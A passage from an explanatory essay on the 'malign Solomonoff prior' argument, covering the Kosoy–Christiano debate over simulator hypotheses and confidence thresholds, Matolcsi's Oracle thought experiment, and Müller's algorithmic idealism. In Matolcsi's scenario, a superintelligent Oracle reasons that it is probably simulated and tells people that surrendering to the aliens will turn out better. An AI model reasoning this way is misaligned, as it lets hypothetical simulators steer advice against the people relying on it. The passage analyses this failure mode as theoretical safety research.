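Kosoy replied that reducing the advantage could be enough for a system with a confidence threshold, which acts only if all the hypotheses above a certain weight agree and otherwise asks a person. Christiano answered that thresholds don't work once the simulators have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The honest hypothesis must therefore be within about 30 bits of the simulators' hypothesis, or it will have less than a billionth of the probability. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't help, because it would include so many hypotheses that the system would constantly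 ask for help.

The invented totals for case A show how uncertain the result is. There, the simulators' hypothesis took 1,230 bits and the honest one 1,400, so the simulators led by 170. Dropping the 400 bits for the bridge rule brings the honest hypothesis to 1,000, and dropping the 200 for the output channel brings the simulators' to 1,030, so the honest one leads by 30. But the simulators' total still includes 100 bits for choosing our camera's stream. Physicalist agents look for their own source code anywhere in the universe, so simulators could run many different agents at once and might avoid most of those 100 bits. They would then lead by as much as 70 bits, far more than Christiano's limit.

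Kosoy asked what advantage a simulator hypothesis would still have without bridge rules. Only the laws of physics would remain to be explained, and she didn't see what it would explain about them that the true hypothesis doesn't. In case A, its advantage is that the simulators' own laws are 100 bits shorter than ours and that they picked our universe because it contains important inductors.

She asked Christiano about a different possibility. Suppose that a study of other universes explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, as one that simulators like to use. Would it then be rational for an AI system to reason about the world by reasoning about simulators? It seems that it would. The constant is the same for everyone, so the milkmaid would have as much reason as the Holy One to believe in simulators.

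They also disagreed about whether a real system would get into this situation. Christiano thought that an inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly. Kosoy said the inductor doesn't have to run the simulators, because it can reason about what they would do. Christiano agreed this would be better but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, since the inductor could learn directly whatever the simulators had learned.

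Christiano eventually suggested that any agent that judges its policies by their consequences should be fine. He wrote that simulators might dominate the predictions of his own experiences, "but not for things I consider morally valuable". Kosoy replied that he might be thinking of updateless decision theory, and that infra-Bayesian physicalism is a precise version of it that specifies more carefully what the agent's goals refer to. Christiano wasn't sure how her agent differed from other agents that don't use Solomonoff induction directly, and the exchange ended with Kosoy unsure which agents he meant.

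The two sides were closer than the argument about 30 bits suggests, since both ended up with agents that evaluate whole policies. But that doesn't help the inductor in the camera example, which only predicts bits. It has no values that would let it discount a simulation, and the people who act on its predictions see only the predictions.

### The same argument without description lengths

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. He imagines that humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When a neighboring alien civilization demands territory, people can go to war or give in, and they ask the Oracle whether their president will approve of each outcome in ten years.

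By normal calculations, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only itself and its observations would take little compute, and that for each real decision of this importance there could be millions of simulated ones. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators want to influence real Oracles. It also estimates that most civilizations running such simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. These civilizations would therefore show it a satisfied president if people gave in and a dissatisfied one if they fought, so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

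A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Like the milkmaid, the farmer reaches a different conclusion because he starts from a different point of view.

In Christiano's version, simulators can succeed with a single simulation in a place that is easy to describe, whereas in Matolcsi's they run many simulations and the places don't matter. Matolcsi considers it "basically irrelevant" whether life can arise in very simple universes, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

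The substitution works only if every simulation counts equally. A million simulations for each real Oracle then give odds of a million to one, or 20 bits. Under the universal prior, the extra bits needed to point to each simulation may cancel that gain, as with Wei Dai's trillion simulations. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, extra copies add no weight. Matolcsi also needs a rule for weighing observers. He notes that simple counting breaks down in an infinite universe, so he falls back on the universal prior there, though he finds it "very wacky" to give a moment more weight because it is easier to describe.

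If he is right, the location cost isn't peculiar to Solomonoff induction. An agent that asks which of many instances it is faces a similar problem, even when no programs are involved. But he doesn't conclude that we should defer to the simulators. He thinks the main mistake was to ask the Oracle for probabilities instead of expected values. A real decision about the war shapes large parts of a universe, whereas a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects little. Suppose, for illustration, that the real decision matters a billion times as much as each simulated one. It then outweighs a million simulated decisions by a factor of 1,000, and people should choose as if the situation were real. This is close to Christiano's final position, and it also requires someone to decide how much each outcome matters.

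### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law* (2017), the physicist Markus Müller takes the opposite approach to Kosoy, keeping the observer's data and giving up the assumption of an external world. An observer's state is a finite string of bits that contains everything the observer remembers and currently observes. New bits arrive one at a time, and a slightly adjusted form of the universal prior gives the chance that the next bit will be a 0 or a 1. In Müller's theory, these chances are the basic facts rather than anyone's beliefs, and no underlying physical world produces the data.

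He then proves that observers should expect something very like a physical world. Let μ be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the observer's next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^-K(μ), the observer's actual chances will approach those given by μ in the long run. Simple rules are therefore the most likely to emerge. An observer who worked out how the program for μ runs could treat that process as the external world. Tracing it back would lead to a simple starting state that resembles a Big Bang.

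Müller's theory has no prior world in which to locate the observer, but it still needs a bridge rule within the world that emerges. The process behind μ contains far more than the observer's bits, so it needs what Müller calls a locator function to read them out. Since μ gives probabilities for those bits, K(μ) has to cover the read-out as well as the laws. For a camera's data stream, this is the length of the honest hypothesis with its bridge rule. The theory therefore keeps the full description length needed to locate the observer, but interprets it differently. Nothing else determines the observer's next bits, so if a simulator program had most of the weight, they really would be the ones the simulators chose, and the inductor couldn't be mistaken in expecting them.

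But Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine. A lead of 30 or 170 bits depends on that choice, so his theory does not predict the winner of such a contest. It does predict that a regularity which has held long enough will probably continue.

Müller also proves a result similar to the agreement theorem that Kosoy hopes for. Suppose Alice finds another observer, Bob, in her emergent world. Her world gives probabilities for what Bob will see next, while Bob's own chances come from the universal prior. Müller shows that the two converge as Bob's state gets longer, provided that Bob survives and never forgets anything. This follows from the same guarantee that limits an inductor's total loss, and like that guarantee, it doesn't rule out a large disagreement about one particular bit.

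Müller acknowledges that requiring observers never to forget is a weakness, and he calls the postulates that contain this requirement deficient. In his restatement, *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he accepts that the model built on bit strings has to be improved. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a related article, withdraws several claims from its first version, including some about personal identity, and describes the approach as a research program that hasn't yet settled the problems it addresses.
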